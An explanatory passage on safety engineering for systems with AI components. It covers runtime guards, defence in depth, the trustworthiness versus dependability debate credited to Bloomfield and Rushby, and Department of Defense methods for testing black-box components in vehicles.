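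Suppose the guard uses a camera and a trained network to find obstacles, and the network doesn't detect a stopped car until it is 30 metres away. The guard has set a limit of 18 metres per second, calculated correctly from the network's output, which showed the road clear for 60 metres. The moving car travels 18 metres during the one-second delay, brakes over the remaining 12 metres, and hits the stopped car at about 55 km/h. Testers again have to find out which images the network gets wrong.

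Engineers can reduce how much depends on the network. Suppose a radar reliably detects solid obstacles up to 30 metres away. A guard that used only this radar would limit the car to about 43 km/h. Trusting the camera network lets engineers raise that limit to 65 km/h.

They can also use both, with the camera network setting the higher limit and the radar triggering the brakes if the network misses something. If this backup has a delay of only 0.2 seconds, the car in the example hits the obstacle at about 40 km/h, but on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8 it stops in time.

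Bloomfield and Rushby recommend *defence in depth*, which means using several layers of guards. The guard nearest the AI component may itself use AI. Simpler or different systems guard it in turn, and the last layer is one that engineers can assure by conventional means. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest restricting the parts that perceive the world to very narrow operating domains. The layers help most if they fail for different reasons, unlike two detectors that both miss pedestrians in fog.

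### Trusting the component or the architecture

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways of assuring a system that contains AI. In the *trustworthiness* perspective, developers try to make the AI component itself reliable enough, through careful training, fine-tuning, internal safeguards and testing. In the *dependability* perspective, engineers trust the component as little as possible and rely on the architecture around it. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability perspective, but see merit in both and expect most systems to combine them.

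Their main argument for architecture is that nobody yet understands AI components well enough to assure them strongly. With good guards, engineers can justify a strong claim about the whole system from a weak claim about the component.

For example, suppose a component makes a dangerous request once in 1,000 hours, and a guard fails to stop one dangerous request in 100,000. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous request gets through once in 100 million hours:

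$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000}$$

Roughly 3,000 hours of representative use without a dangerous request could support the claim about the component, but the evidence for the guard would have to come mainly from its design. Engineers have long used similar methods to protect critical systems from bought-in software whose origins they couldn't check.

Bloomfield and Rushby also criticise researchers working on trustworthy components for often failing to assess the possible harms realistically, or to ask how confident people need to be that the harms won't occur. Even if a component becomes much more reliable, people may still be unable to justify a limit on how often it fails.

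There are also good reasons to work on the component itself. A guard can catch an error only if engineers can define the error clearly enough for the guard to detect it. They can do this for excessive speed, but it is much harder for a summary of a night's alarms at a nuclear plant, which may mislead through its emphasis even if every sentence is true. When the guard relies on AI for perception, the reliability of that AI limits what the architecture can achieve.

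A better component also makes the system more useful. If a network constantly reports obstacles that aren't there, the guard can keep everyone safe by stopping the car, but the car won't reach its destination. Stopping also isn't always safe. A train can usually halt when something goes wrong, but an aircraft has to keep flying.

Some accidents happen even though every part does what its designers intended. A guard might brake hard for a real obstacle and cause the lorry behind to hit the car. Bloomfield and Rushby call accidents from such interactions *system failures*, and say that engineers often cause them by drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. For example, a designer who tests the guard only on an empty track would miss the risk of a collision from behind.

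Engineers have to decide how much of their safety case should depend on the component. The safety case for the radar-only car at 43 km/h doesn't rely on the camera network's reliability at all, while the case for the car at 65 km/h relies on it heavily. Engineers have strong reason to rely on the system's architecture when a simple physical limit would prevent the harm. A guard can do less when the harm comes from what an output means, so safety then depends more on the component and on the people who check its work.

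Bloomfield and Rushby also consider *resilience*, the ability to recover after a failure and learn from it. Resilience suits new technology if some failures are tolerable, but they caution that it doesn't directly apply where a failure would be irreversible.

### The US defence guidebook on black-box components

The Department of Defense asks testers to combine both approaches. In its example of the black-box problem, a vision component might make a vehicle stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the object's shape. Tests with ordinary stop signs would not reveal this, but a tester who suspected it could try a red shop awning and a badly faded sign.

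The department lists ten methods that can help with black-box components. Several look for failures from the outside:

- testing the AI model on its own
- adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail
- automated searches for unusual results and for the boundaries where behaviour changes
- tests that combine real equipment with simulations
- continuous testing during development
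- further testing after the military has accepted the system

Another method, which the department calls *cognitive instrumentation*, records the internal steps of the system's decisions. An open system architecture makes it easier to work with separate modules. A guard monitors the system while it runs. An *assurance case* sets out the argument that the system is safe, with the evidence for each step.

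The department acknowledges that these tests can cover little of the input space. It calls for comprehensive tests of the whole system, but estimates that the possible combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and other conditions could easily number in the billions or trillions.

*Runtime assurance* can make live testing safer. The department describes it as a predictable layer around the AI component that can take control and bring the system to a safe state. It works with any algorithm that is compatible with its interfaces, and it lets testers try conditions they would otherwise avoid.

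This also helps with the simulator problem. Testers could run the vision component on a real vehicle before they know which factors matter to it, while a guard limits the vehicle's speed and keeps it on the range. If the vehicle ignored a stop sign, they would have evidence of the failure without putting anyone in danger. They could then use the recorded decisions to build a response model and improve the simulator.

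The department warns that guards make a system more complex, use computing power and need testing of their own. It says that it is a significant challenge to define the boundary of safe behaviour when many factors are involved, and to check that boundary while the system is running. It also suggests that machine learning may help a guard to recognise unusual behaviour. Any part of the guard that uses machine learning also has an unknown worst case, so engineers need another layer to keep the system safe when that part is wrong.
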